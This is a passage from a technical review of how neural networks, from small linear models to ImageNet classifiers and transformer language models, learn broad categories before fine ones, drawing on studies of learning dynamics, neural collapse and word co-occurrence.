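Suppose the network also has to learn about a car, a boat, a chair and a table. This second domain has the same structure as the first, with a broad split between vehicles and furniture, but none of its properties applies to living things. Each of its items also appears in training only a quarter as often.

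Because the domains share no items or properties, their modes don't mix. Exposure simply slows every mode in the rarer domain by the same factor:

da/dt = 2fa (s − a)

Here f is how frequently an item appears in training, relative to the living things. With f = ¼, every half-rise time is four times as long.

| Distinction | Living things | Vehicles and furniture, a quarter of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
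| Common to all four items | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| Broad split | 1.49 | 5.9 |
| Fine splits | 2.30 | 9.2 |

Each domain still follows the coarse-first order, but the order breaks down across the two domains. The network tells a canary from a salmon at 2.30 but takes until 5.9 to tell vehicles from furniture. The rarer domain's broad split falls behind the common domain's fine splits once the rarer domain gets less than about 65% as much exposure, so a fourfold difference is more than enough. Real training data varies far more, with some subjects coming up thousands of times as often as others. The theory therefore predicts the order of splits within one evenly sampled hierarchy, but not whether a broad distinction in one subject should come before a narrow one in another.

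Unequal exposure can also make learning look coarse-first, even in a single-layer network. Such a network reaches half strength on the living things at time 0.69 and on the rarer domain at time 2.8, so it would learn broad labels first if they were more common than narrow ones.

### Why children say "dog" before "animal"

The main objection from psychology is the basic-level effect, an advantage for categories at a middle level of generality. Children usually learn to say "dog" before "animal" or "bulldog", and adults are generally faster to call something a bird than to call it an animal or a kingfisher. If broad distinctions came first, we would expect children to learn the broad words first too.

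Rogers and McClelland reply, and Saxe and colleagues agree, that words are a poor guide to the order in which concepts form. The basic-level effect comes mostly from naming tasks, and most of the early differentiation may be over by the time a child can name things. Rogers and McClelland's *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* dates the broad categories to the first year of life. The greater frequency of "dog" in everyday speech may explain the rest of the effect.

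The four-item network shows that this reply can work. Suppose the network has finished learning about its four items and then learns two names for the canary, "animal" and "canary", by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to the names. If both names appear equally often in training, the output "animal" reaches half strength first, at 0.32 units of time compared with 0.46 for "canary". But if "canary" appears one and a half times as often as "animal", it reaches half strength first, even though the network's concepts formed in the coarse-first order.

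Semantic dementia, which destroys specific knowledge before general knowledge, also supports separating naming from knowledge. *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification* points out that patients often keep a broad category after losing a narrower one within it. This conflicts with one explanation of the basic-level effect, that seeing a robin activates "bird" directly and "animal" only by way of "bird". If that were right, a patient who lost "bird" should lose "animal" too.

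The reply does not explain some laboratory results. Saxe and colleagues note that people learning invented categories often learn the middle level first, even when the experimenters have carefully equalised the frequencies. A preverbal stage can't explain this result in adults either. Something in the structure of the categories must be giving the middle level an advantage.

Saxe and colleagues show what that structure could be. The similarity of two items is the share of properties on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. In one example, eight items are divided into two domains, each containing two middle-level categories of two items. Similarity is 0.6 for items in the same middle-level category, −0.2 for items from different categories within a domain and 0 for items from different domains. The squared strengths of the modes are then proportional to 1.2 for the split between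 domains, 2.0 for the splits between middle-level categories and 0.4 for the splits between individual items, so a deep linear network would learn the middle level first.

This condition is hard to meet, however. In a regular tree, a middle-level split is stronger than the broad one above it only if neighbouring categories within a domain are less alike than items from different domains. Dogs, for example, would need to have less in common with birds than with chairs. An experimenter can easily invent categories like that, and a task that draws attention only to the differences between dogs and birds might have the same effect. But the condition seems unlikely to hold for everything a child learns about animals and furniture, so frequency is the better explanation for children's early words.

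### Data that isn't a tree

Many categories do not nest inside one another. Whether an animal is male or female has nothing to do with whether it is a bird or a fish, and people group foods by meal as well as by type (fruit, meat, grain). When two groupings cut across each other like this, under the theory, the order in which a network learns them depends only on their strength.

Even one property of this kind can rearrange a small hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues added "brightly coloured" to the four-item example as a property of the canary and the rose. The animal–plant mode survived, but two new modes replaced the two finest ones, which had separated canary from salmon and oak from rose. One new mode separated bright items from dull ones, and the other separated the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose. The distinctions involving the salmon changed even though its own properties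 had not.

With a few more such properties, the network can learn the new grouping first. Suppose that the canary and the rose are bright, and that the salmon and the oak are dull. The bright–dull and animal–plant splits then each have one shared property on each side, and both modes have a singular value of √3. If bright things are also easy to spot and dull things are well camouflaged, the singular value of the bright–dull mode rises to √5. That mode reaches half strength at 1.21, before the animal–plant mode at 1.49. A biologist would call the animal–plant split more fundamental, but the order in which the network learns the two splits depends only on the number of shared properties.

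Researchers can miss cross-cutting structure if they use a method that always returns a hierarchy. Hierarchical cluster analysis, which repeatedly merges the most similar items or groups, draws a tree for any dataset. In *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe warn that such a tree can look revealing and still hide cross-cutting structure, and they illustrate this with a natural dataset.

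Noise is a further problem, because it can hide a narrow category for good. Saxe and colleagues analysed a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, buried in a table of N_o items and N_f properties. The network can pick out the category only if

SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a ratio of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties scores 1.26 and the network finds it. One of 30 items sharing 30 properties scores 0.71. No mode of the data then lines up with the category, and more training won't help. In noisy data, a fine distinction that has not appeared by a late checkpoint may not be on its way at all.

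### Other learning rules

Gradient descent is only one rule for changing a network's weights, and the brain may well use another. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) asked which rules produce the coarse-first order. They trained networks with 32 hidden units and extremely small starting weights on eight living things with 15 properties, and varied the learning rule by adjusting two parameters.

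The first dial sets how strongly the output layer feeds back to the hidden layer. At zero, the learning rule is gradient descent. At +1, it is contrastive Hebbian learning, which adjusts the weights according to the difference between the network's activity when it gives its own answer and its activity when the correct answer is imposed on the output. At −1, feedback suppresses the hidden layer, roughly as in predictive coding, a theory in which higher brain areas cancel signals they can already predict. The second dial adds a Hebbian term to the learning rule for the first layer of weights. A positive setting strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not the network's answer was right, and a negative setting weakens them.

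A large share of the settings reduced the training error to zero, but only some of them produced progressive differentiation. Cao and colleagues measured the average delay between learning one level of the hierarchy and the next. Delays were long for a range of settings around gradient descent, including contrastive Hebbian learning and moderate values of both parameters. With feedback at −1, the network learned every level except the finest at about the same time. With a strong positive Hebbian term, it learned quickly, with little delay between levels, and its hidden layer showed no trace of the hierarchy. With a strong negative term, it learned only the broad categories in the same training time.

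The strong Hebbian result looks a lot like lazy learning. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs contain no hierarchy for the Hebbian term to pick up. This term probably builds a first layer that treats all the items alike, and the second layer then learns much as a single-layer network would. If so, the result depends on the inputs as well as the rule. Cao and colleagues deliberately chose inputs without structure, and they accept that Hebbian learning could show progressive differentiation if the inputs were hierarchical too.

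Two learning rules can also produce the same answers but generalise differently. In one network, whose rule combined feedback of +1 with a very small negative Hebbian term, the representations of close relatives such as the oak and the pine moved in opposite directions during training. Cao and colleagues then taught this network a new fact about the oak. Unlike networks trained by gradient descent, it did not extend the fact to other items according to how closely they were related to the oak, even at the end of training.

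These experiments did not test the learning rules that engineers mostly use for large networks today. Those rules are variants of gradient descent that rescale the step for each weight, often taking relatively larger steps where the gradient has been small. The coarse-first order arises because weak modes produce small gradients early on, so this rescaling could narrow the gap between when a network learns broad distinctions and when it learns fine ones. Cao and colleagues studied only linear networks. They left to future work nonlinear networks and second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature of the error.

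## Do image classifiers learn superclasses before classes?

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, learn superclasses before classes. Networks of several designs can tell animals from artefacts after a few epochs of training, but need dozens more to tell one kind of animal or artefact from another. These networks are nonlinear and start from pixels, and some are trained with optimisers that rescale the step for each weight, so the coarse-first order doesn't depend on the simplifications of the linear theory. It is less clear how much earlier the networks learn superclasses, or whether the order has much to do with what the classes mean.

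### Broad classes are easier to guess

Suppose 1,000 classes fall into three equal groups, and a classifier names the right class for 20% of photographs. If its errors fall evenly on the other classes, about a third of them land in the right group by chance. The classifier then scores 20% + 80%/3, or about 47%, on the groups, even though it has learned nothing about them.

Dividing each score by its final value doesn't solve the problem. If the classifier finishes at 80% on the classes, luck raises its final score on the groups to about 87%. At the earlier point, it had therefore reached 25% of its final accuracy on classes but 54% of its final accuracy on groups, so a plot of these relative scores would show the groups well ahead.

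Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, correct for this by subtracting chance from both scores:

G(t) = (A(t) − B) / (A(T) − B)

Here A(t) is the accuracy after t epochs, T is the epoch with the best accuracy and B is the accuracy of random guessing. In the example, B is 33.3% for the groups and 0.1% for the classes. The gain G is 25% for both, so the apparent lead disappears.

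They also used a control, scoring the same network on random groups of the same sizes as the real superclasses. A random group might contain a teapot, a beagle and a volcano. The expected accuracy on three such groups is

p + (1 − p) × (q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)

where p is the accuracy on classes and each q is one group's share of the photographs. The first term counts the photographs that the network classifies correctly, and the second counts the errors that land in the right group by luck. The real superclasses in the main experiment contain 522, 398 and 80 classes, so the squares add up to 0.44 and chance is 44%, not 33%. For a network with 79% accuracy on classes, the formula predicts 88.2% on the random groups, and the measured figure was 87.6%.

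A score on random groups is thus the class score plus lucky guesses. If the network scores higher on the real superclasses, the reason must be which classes they contain. The control also covers a case that the formula misses. A network that always answered with some kind of artefact would score 52% on the real superclasses, above the calculated chance level, but it could score the same on random groups by always answering with a class from a random group of 522.

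### Six epochs against 64

Malashin and colleagues trained four networks from random weights, using only the 1,000 class labels. Three were convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3), which slide small filters across an image. The fourth was a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine them. The team took each network's most likely class and looked up its superclass in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The three top-level superclasses were artefacts, animals and everything else, such as plants, fungi and geological formations.

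In every network, relative accuracy rose much faster on the real superclasses than on the random groups. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy in 6 epochs on the real superclasses and in 64 on the random groups. The 95% threshold isn't corrected for chance, but this hardly affects the comparison. ResNet-50 finished at 97.7% on the real superclasses and 87.6% on the random groups, so the threshold is about 91% of the chance-corrected gain on the real superclasses and 90% on the random groups.

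If networks learn the hierarchy one level at a time, from the top down, the lead of superclasses over classes should shrink as the superclasses get narrower. Malashin and colleagues tested this on animal photographs, which they divided into 2 to 18 groups.

| Number of animal groups | Epochs to 95% of best accuracy, real groups | Epochs to 95% of best accuracy, random groups | Random divided by real |
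|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

Some of the rise in the number of epochs occurs because guessing correctly among 18 groups is harder than between 2. But the number levels off at 114 for the random groups, while it keeps rising for the real ones.

How the team grouped the classes made little difference. When they took 72 superclasses of very unequal size directly from one level of WordNet, ResNet-50 needed 31 epochs for the real groups and 114 for the random ones. The smaller ResNet-18 needed 31 and 88, so the larger network learned the broad distinctions no faster and took longer to converge on the fine ones. The superclasses also had a clear lead in MobileNet-V3, which was trained with a different optimiser, RMSprop, that rescales the step for each weight.

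The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes in 20 superclasses. ResNet-18 again improved faster on the real superclasses than on random groups, but the difference was clearest on the training images, where the estimates were less noisy. Malashin and colleagues point out that each superclass has only five classes and that some boundaries between superclasses are loose, such as the one between "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2".

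They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes that form five superclasses. Superclass learning was ahead of class learning within the first few hundred steps. This is weak evidence about learning order, because BERT had learned a great deal about words before the experiment.

### How much of the lead is real?

The size of the lead depends on what counts as learned. When ResNet-50 passed the 95% threshold for the three superclasses, it still put about 7% of photographs in the wrong one, three times its final error of 2.3%. Malashin and colleagues plotted error relative to its final value and found that, for the first 10 to 20 epochs, superclass error was further from its final value than class error was. Someone who needs a classifier that almost never mistakes an animal for an artefact would therefore not say the network had learned the distinction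 by epoch 6.

Accuracy can also make a network seem to learn superclasses before classes when it is learning both at the same rate. Suppose a network's activity for each category follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that by the end of training two superclasses lie 4 units apart and two classes within one of them lie 2 units apart. The best possible accuracy is then 97.7% for the superclasses and 84.1% for the classes. When the network has learned half of each distinction, so that both distances are half their final size, the accuracies are 84.1% and 69.1%. Superclass accuracy has then made 72% of its final gain over chance, while class accuracy has made 56%.

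This probably accounts for part of the gap between 6 and 64 epochs. Random groups don't control for it, because they aren't further apart than the classes. We also need to look at the network's errors and representations to find out whether it learns in stages.

### Errors and layers

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) noticed the pattern in classifiers' errors some years earlier. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, they built a tool for inspecting confusion matrices, which show how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. When they sorted the classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors of fully trained ImageNet classifiers fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. They then trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and found that the two blocks were visible after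 the first epoch. After the second, the blocks were more distinct, and smaller ones had begun to form inside them.

Alsallakh and colleagues suggested that networks learn broad groups first because the early layers settle first and are enough to separate those groups. They reported that a linear probe on the early layers separated high-level groups nearly as well as the output layer did. Malashin and colleagues found a larger gap in ResNet-18, where a probe on the first block of layers put 73% of photographs in the right one of the three superclasses, compared with 95.5% for a probe on the last block. Probes on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer also improved steadily from layer to layer. The two studies used different networks and groups, but the newer one covers more architectures and counts against Alsallakh and colleagues' explanation.

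In the 2017 study, Alsallakh and colleagues also added branches to AlexNet that predicted broad groups from the early layers and narrower ones from later layers. With these branches, the share of photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. It isn't clear that the hierarchy was responsible, because the branches also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, which branches that predicted random groups would have provided too. Malashin and colleagues suspect that explicit hierarchies are rare in the best classifiers because networks learn the broad groups by themselves in the first few epochs.

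### Distances between classes

A more direct test compares the distances between classes inside the network with their distances in WordNet. Malashin and colleagues sampled photographs from every class and compressed the network's activity to ten numbers per photograph, because the raw distances mostly reflected the overall spread of the data. They did this with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then measured how close each class's photographs came to those of every other class. In WordNet, the distance between two classes was the number of steps on the shortest path between them. The correlation between the two sets of distances rose steeply in the first 5 epochs of ResNet-50's training, peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers midway through, and then declined.

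This correlation combines the broad and fine levels. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, measured the two levels separately. They trained AlexNet for 50 epochs and grouped its classes into 19 broad concepts, such as bird and device. The correlation with WordNet across the 19 concepts levelled off at 0.65 within the first epoch, when the network classified only 8.9% of photographs correctly. The correlation within concepts, which reflects distinctions such as crane versus flamingo, took about 40 epochs to level off, at an average of 0.38.

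I think of no better evidence that image classifiers learn in stages than this contrast, because lucky guesses cannot inflate either figure.

The gap may still be somewhat exaggerated, because each figure for the 19 concepts is an average over many classes, and averaging removes noise that remains in the finer comparisons.

*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) found a similar sequence in six more recent networks, all trained with Adam, another optimiser that rescales each weight's step. It used Mini-ImageNet and compared the weights that lead to each class's output, assuming that the network treats two classes as similar if their weights are similar. The match between these similarities and WordNet improved mostly in the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept making large gains for 50 to 100.

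Architecture affected the timing. After 5 epochs, the weights of ResNet-18 already fell into clear blocks for animals and artefacts, but those of SwinV2, a vision transformer, barely did. By epoch 200 the two networks looked almost the same. Even in ResNet-18, the errors took longer than the weights to reflect this division, and early in training the network often confused animals with artefacts.

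### Why the hierarchy fades late in training

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is a likely explanation for the decline in the correlation with WordNet. It appears when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images. In the last layer before the output, the network's representations of all the images in a class converge on their mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between every pair. The output weights line up with these means, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

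For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). With 1,000 classes this is about −0.001, so every pair is almost at right angles. At this limit, the mean for tabby cats is as far from the mean for Siamese cats as from the mean for teapots, so the distances between means do not reflect the class hierarchy. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) notes that such a classifier does not systematically confuse particular classes.

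Training pushes in this direction because the labels treat all wrong answers as equally wrong. For a picture of a tabby, "Siamese cat" is as wrong as "teapot". Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even once all its answers are right. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that the fully collapsed arrangement minimises this error when every class has the same number of examples. Early in training, similar-looking classes lie close together because the network has not yet separated them. Later, most of the remaining error is between these classes, and the network reduces it by pushing them apart until they are no closer than any other pair.

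Malashin and colleagues looked for collapse at both levels in a larger network, ResNet-152, which they trained for 350 epochs without augmentation (randomly cropping or flipping the images). It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images but only 65% on new ones. Several signs of collapse, including the shrinking spread within each category, appeared earlier for the three superclasses than for the 1,000 classes. But collapse was only partial for the superclasses, because their means never reached equal angles.

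Even in this network, the class means kept some of the hierarchy until the last epoch. Collapse did not appear on new images or when the team trained the network with augmentation, which most practical training uses. So the hierarchy weakens in ordinary classifiers but doesn't disappear.

A network trained only on broad labels can also keep finer classes separate in its representations. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another set of small images, into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on only those five labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones. An automatic clustering method recovered the original classes from these well enough to classify new images with 93% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on all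 ten labels. DenseNet, another convolutional design, showed the same structure, but VGG, an older one, did not.

### Shared looks or shared meaning?

In the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues, networks learn coarse distinctions first because items share properties, such as moving or having roots. ImageNet labels don't share properties, since each photograph has one correct label and "beagle" has no more in common with "poodle" than with "teapot". By the counting rule from the four-item example, every mode of such labels would have the same strength, so the labels would not cause the network to learn any mode first. If the labels don't produce the coarse-first order, it must come from resemblances between the photographs.

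Yang and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When they paired ten classes arbitrarily under five labels, the network's representations clustered by the original classes before they clustered by label, even though an airplane and a dog had the same label. Broad categories that matched no visual resemblance therefore didn't come first in the representations. A network trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100 mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but separated both bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains. With random superclasses, the classes inside each group separated much more clearly. The network seems to merge classes under one label most readily when they look alike.

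Animals often appear outdoors and household objects indoors, but the relevant resemblances are not just between backgrounds. Huang and colleagues retrained AlexNet on photographs in which everything except a single object was painted white. The retrained network's similarities between classes correlated at 0.83 with those of the standard network, and they developed along a similar path. The resemblances are not mainly in the raw pixels either. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) compared several measures of similarity between CIFAR-100 classes. A network's confusions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with similarity in WordNet, but only 0.21 with low-level visual similarity, such as average differences in pixel brightness.

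This result is weak evidence that meaning matters more than looks, because pixel measures capture little of what makes two pictures look alike. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes these measures a great deal. A classifier can detect fur, wheels and legs wherever they occur, and these features follow the WordNet hierarchy more closely than pixel measures do because related things tend to share them. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the features common to a broad group were often shapes, poses and backgrounds. Some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because the two have similar poses in photographs.

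If shared meaning were enough for a network to group classes, it should group devices, which are related by function but look different, as readily as birds, which look alike. Alsallakh and colleagues found no units that responded distinctly to devices as a group. Huang and colleagues found that a fully trained AlexNet matched WordNet much better for living things (0.70) than for artefacts (0.41), which people classify largely by use. Both results favour visual similarity as the explanation. Neither study compared learning times for groups of the same size but different visual similarity, which would be the most direct test.

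The way broad categories are defined also affects how closely networks match people. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes. Training on as few as eight classes derived from an existing network's features produced a network that matched activity in human and monkey visual cortex at least as well as one trained on all 1,000 labels. Training on classes derived from raw pixels produced a worse match than no training. Mehta and Bonner did not study the order of learning, but their results show that breadth alone doesn't make a category similar to the ones people use.

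### Networks trained without class labels

Self-supervised networks offer another way to separate the effects of labels from those of images. They learn from photographs alone, for example by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations. If the broad categories come from visual resemblance, these networks should learn them too.

Image networks learn superclasses at least by the end of training. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) describes a self-supervised network trained on headcam video from one child. Its representations grouped ImageNet classes into categories such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares the self-supervised network DINOv2 with a network trained on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 had at least one unit that separated members from non-members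 reasonably well for 9 of 12 superclasses, and the labelled network did for 11 of 12. The labelled network also had more such units per superclass. Networks can therefore learn broad categories from images without labels, but labels make those categories sharper.

Language seems to matter more at the fine level. *Data or Language Supervision*

A 2025 paper compares DINO, a self-supervised method, with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, when both are trained on the same images. They did about equally well on general datasets such as ImageNet, but CLIP was clearly better at distinguishing car models. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports a similar difference when networks are compared with human similarity judgements. Self-supervised networks modestly captured people's broad categories but not their finer ones, and CLIP models matched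 the finer ones best.

These networks were all fully trained, so they show which distinctions images can support, not when a network learns them. There is less evidence on timing. In *HEX* (2024), accuracy on both superclasses and classes rose during self-supervised training, but the two curves aren't corrected for chance, so we can't tell from them which came first. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) follows individual features of an image–text model from 1% of training to the end. Many concepts appeared early, and some later changed into entirely different ones, but the study did not sort them by how broad they were. It also notes that few researchers have traced how concepts develop in such models, because developers rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training.

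## Do language models learn broad word categories before narrow ones?

Small language models trained on artificial sentences learn broad word categories before narrow ones. Evidence from natural text suggests the same order, but there is less of it. GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI, separates classes of verbs no later than the verbs within a class. In the Pythia models, a family released with many checkpoints for research on training, dozens of word categories become readable in the same short stretch of training. But those categories are all roughly equally broad, so their timing can't show whether broad ones come first.

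A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It isn't given labels that identify a robin as a bird, so it has to learn the category from the words that appear around "robin".

### Rumelhart's facts as sentences

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) turned Rumelhart's facts about eight plants and animals into 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". They trained a very small transformer to predict the last word of each sentence from its item ("robin") and relation ("can").

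Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a series of layers. An attention layer adds information from earlier words to each word's list, while the list's existing contents bypass the layer unchanged. Jones and McClelland's model has only one attention layer, so information can reach the output by two routes. The relation comes directly before the missing word, so it can bypass attention and reach the output through two sets of weights. The item is one word further back, so it has to go through attention, on a route with four sets of weights.

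Perfect prediction is impossible here. "Robin can" continues with "grow", "move" or "fly" equally often, so the best a model can do is give each a probability of one third. The error on a sentence is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual last word. Jones and McClelland split this error in two:

−log p = −log r − log (p/r)

Here r is the total probability that the model gives to words that can follow the relation. After "can", these include "fly" and "swim" but not "wings". The first part of the error is high when the model gives too much probability to words that don't fit the relation. The second part is high when the model distributes probability poorly among the words that do fit.

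The first part fell quickly and the second slowly. A model that gives all 36 possible endings the same probability has a total error of about 330 over the 92 sentences, and the lowest achievable total is 103. Learning how often each ending follows each relation lowers the total to about 194. This is 60% of the possible improvement, and the model can achieve it without telling a robin from an oak. The transformer learns base rates first, like the networks that Rubruck and colleagues studied, but it learns a separate set for each relation.

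The relation has two advantages over the item. Its base rates are the strongest mode in the data, and they reach the output through fewer sets of weights, so fewer layers depend on each other to learn. In this first phase, the model is therefore relying on the nearest word, which is a different kind of simplicity from learning a broad category.

The categories appear in the second phase, once the item starts to affect the prediction. The strongest remaining mode separates plants from animals. The two after that mostly separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. The next mode is for colour, because three of the four closest pairs contain one red and one yellow member, followed by one that mostly separates the oak from the pine. Jones and McClelland found that the stronger modes emerged first and rose more steeply, as the linear theory predicts, although their model is nonlinear and minimises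 a different error. The model's predictions for plants and animals diverged first, then those for trees and flowers, and finally those for the two trees.

The model also over-generalised. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, yet the probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose for a while. It fell when the mode separating the two trees began to grow.

To check whether the toy model resembles real ones, Jones and McClelland compared the similarities between its eight item embeddings with those in ten large pretrained language models. The average correlation was 0.73. This is encouraging, but eight items give only 28 pairs, and the large models had finished training, so the comparison doesn't show the order in which they learned. The toy network also had only one earlier word to attend to, so it hardly had to change where it directed its attention. Large models must learn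 which earlier noun matters in sentences such as "the robin in the tree has wings".

### A grammar without meaning

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, used an artificial language whose words mean nothing. It has four main categories, M, N, P and Q, with 40 words in each, and every sentence takes one word from each category in that order. N, P and Q are each divided into halves, and if a sentence's N word comes from the first half of N, its P and Q words must come from the first halves of their categories too. P and Q are divided further into quarters of ten words, and the quarter that the P word comes from determines which quarter the Q word comes from. An extra word at the start or end of each sentence keeps the model from relying on absolute position.

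They trained a one-layer transformer on this language for 150,000 steps and plotted its embeddings of the P and Q words every 1,000 steps. By step 24,000 the words had separated into P and Q. The halves were visible at step 69,000 and the quarters at step 134,000. They got these three figures from a single run, by looking at embeddings that a second network had compressed to two dimensions.

The team then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the right main category, half and quarter at the end of a sentence. The main category led throughout, followed by the half and then the quarter. But this order was partly guaranteed. Every word in the right quarter is also in the right half and the right main category, so a broader group can't get less probability than a narrower one inside it. Lucky guesses cause the same problem in image classifiers.

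One model's ranking of the possible endings is more convincing. After 15,000 steps, the model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word, but mixed the ten correct ones with the 30 incorrect ones. It ranked some endings that had never occurred in training above others that had. The model had learned the main category but not yet its parts.

The linear theory suggests that the main category had an advantage besides its breadth. At the end of a sentence, each M word is compatible with all 40 Q words, each N word with 20 and each P word with ten. The M word is therefore evidence only for the main category, the N word for the main category and the half, and the P word for all three levels. In a linear network that weights the three words equally, the patterns for these levels have singular values in the ratio √3 : √2 : 1. If the network received only the P word, the singular values would be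 equal. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott repeated the experiment with the categories in six different orders and got the same result each time, but Q always came last, after three other words, so the main category had the extra evidence in every order.

Those ratios are also too small to explain the gaps. They would make the quarters take somewhat less than twice as long as the main categories, but in the plotted run the quarters took more than five times as long. The network's small size may account for some of the difference. Each embedding had only four numbers, which left little room for fine distinctions until the model had arranged the broad ones efficiently.

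### Why natural text contains a hierarchy

The linear theory applies to natural text only if broad categories form strong patterns in ordinary word use. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that they do if words closer together in WordNet also occur near each other more often.

They measured the association between two words i and j as

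M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies. The association is zero if the words appear together only as often as expected by chance. Nava and Wyart found that the average association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. Their fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. This gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal" (one step), 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps) and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree" (four steps).

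We can use the curve to find the modes for a small tree of seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. The modes' strengths are called eigenvalues here because the same words label the table's rows and columns, but they play the same role as the singular values in the linear theory. To find the strength of a split, we add the associations between words on the same side and subtract those between words on opposite sides. The plant–animal split has three related words on each side, and their associations with one another add to its strength. The bird–fish split has only one word on each side, and the association between the two is subtracted.

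| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Predicted half-rise time |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all seven words | 3.47 | 0.84 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 | 1.03 |
| Birds against fish, or flowers against trees | 1.80 | 1.44 |

Nava and Wyart prove that the broader of two such splits is at least as strong in any tree that branches evenly in two, as long as the association is positive and falls with distance. Swapping the two branches below a word changes none of the distances, which keeps the main splits from mixing. The table of associations that determines a narrower split's strength is then one corner of the table for a broader split, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue.

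The half-rise times in the table are not part of Nava and Wyart's proof, which concerns the geometry of the final embeddings. Word2vec, an older and simpler method than the transformer, gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors to reflect which words occur together. Nava and Wyart build on Karkada and colleagues (2025), who showed that the strongest patterns in M determine these vectors. If a model fits M by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from very small vectors, each pattern follows the same growth equation as a mode in a two-layer linear network. The times in the table assume a starting strength of 0.01. The model learns the broad split before the finer one, as expected, but the finer split takes only about 40% longer.

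To test the geometry, Nava and Wyart sampled many small trees from WordNet, each with 15 words, and compared their predicted patterns with actual embeddings. The strongest patterns in both word2vec and the output weights of Gemma 2B, a Google language model, matched the predictions much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. The result held for trees of cognitive terms as well as trees of living things. It doesn't require a component designed to handle hierarchies, since word2vec has none. But the tests used only words with a single sense and trees with exactly two branches at every point, and they examined models only after training.

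### From neighbouring words to the next word

A language model learns which words can follow a given context, rather than which words occur together. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyse this task using a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, with a 1 wherever the word follows that context in the training text. They subtract the average from each column and split the result into modes. Two words belong together in a mode if they can complete the same contexts, even if they never appear in the same sentence.

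If the model can choose any vector for each word and context, starts with small vectors and minimises the squared error, it follows the same equations as in Saxe and colleagues' work and again learns the stronger modes first. Real language models minimise cross-entropy instead. The modes then affect one another, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no proof for that case. The vectors in real models also have far fewer dimensions than there are words, unlike those in the theory.

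Their experiments with cross-entropy nevertheless showed the expected order. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20, the model could tell contexts that fit any animal from contexts that fit any plant. Narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. In a separate test with no hierarchy, two classes had many examples and two had one each. The model separated the common classes first. A strong mode can therefore reflect how often a category appears just as easily as how broad it is.

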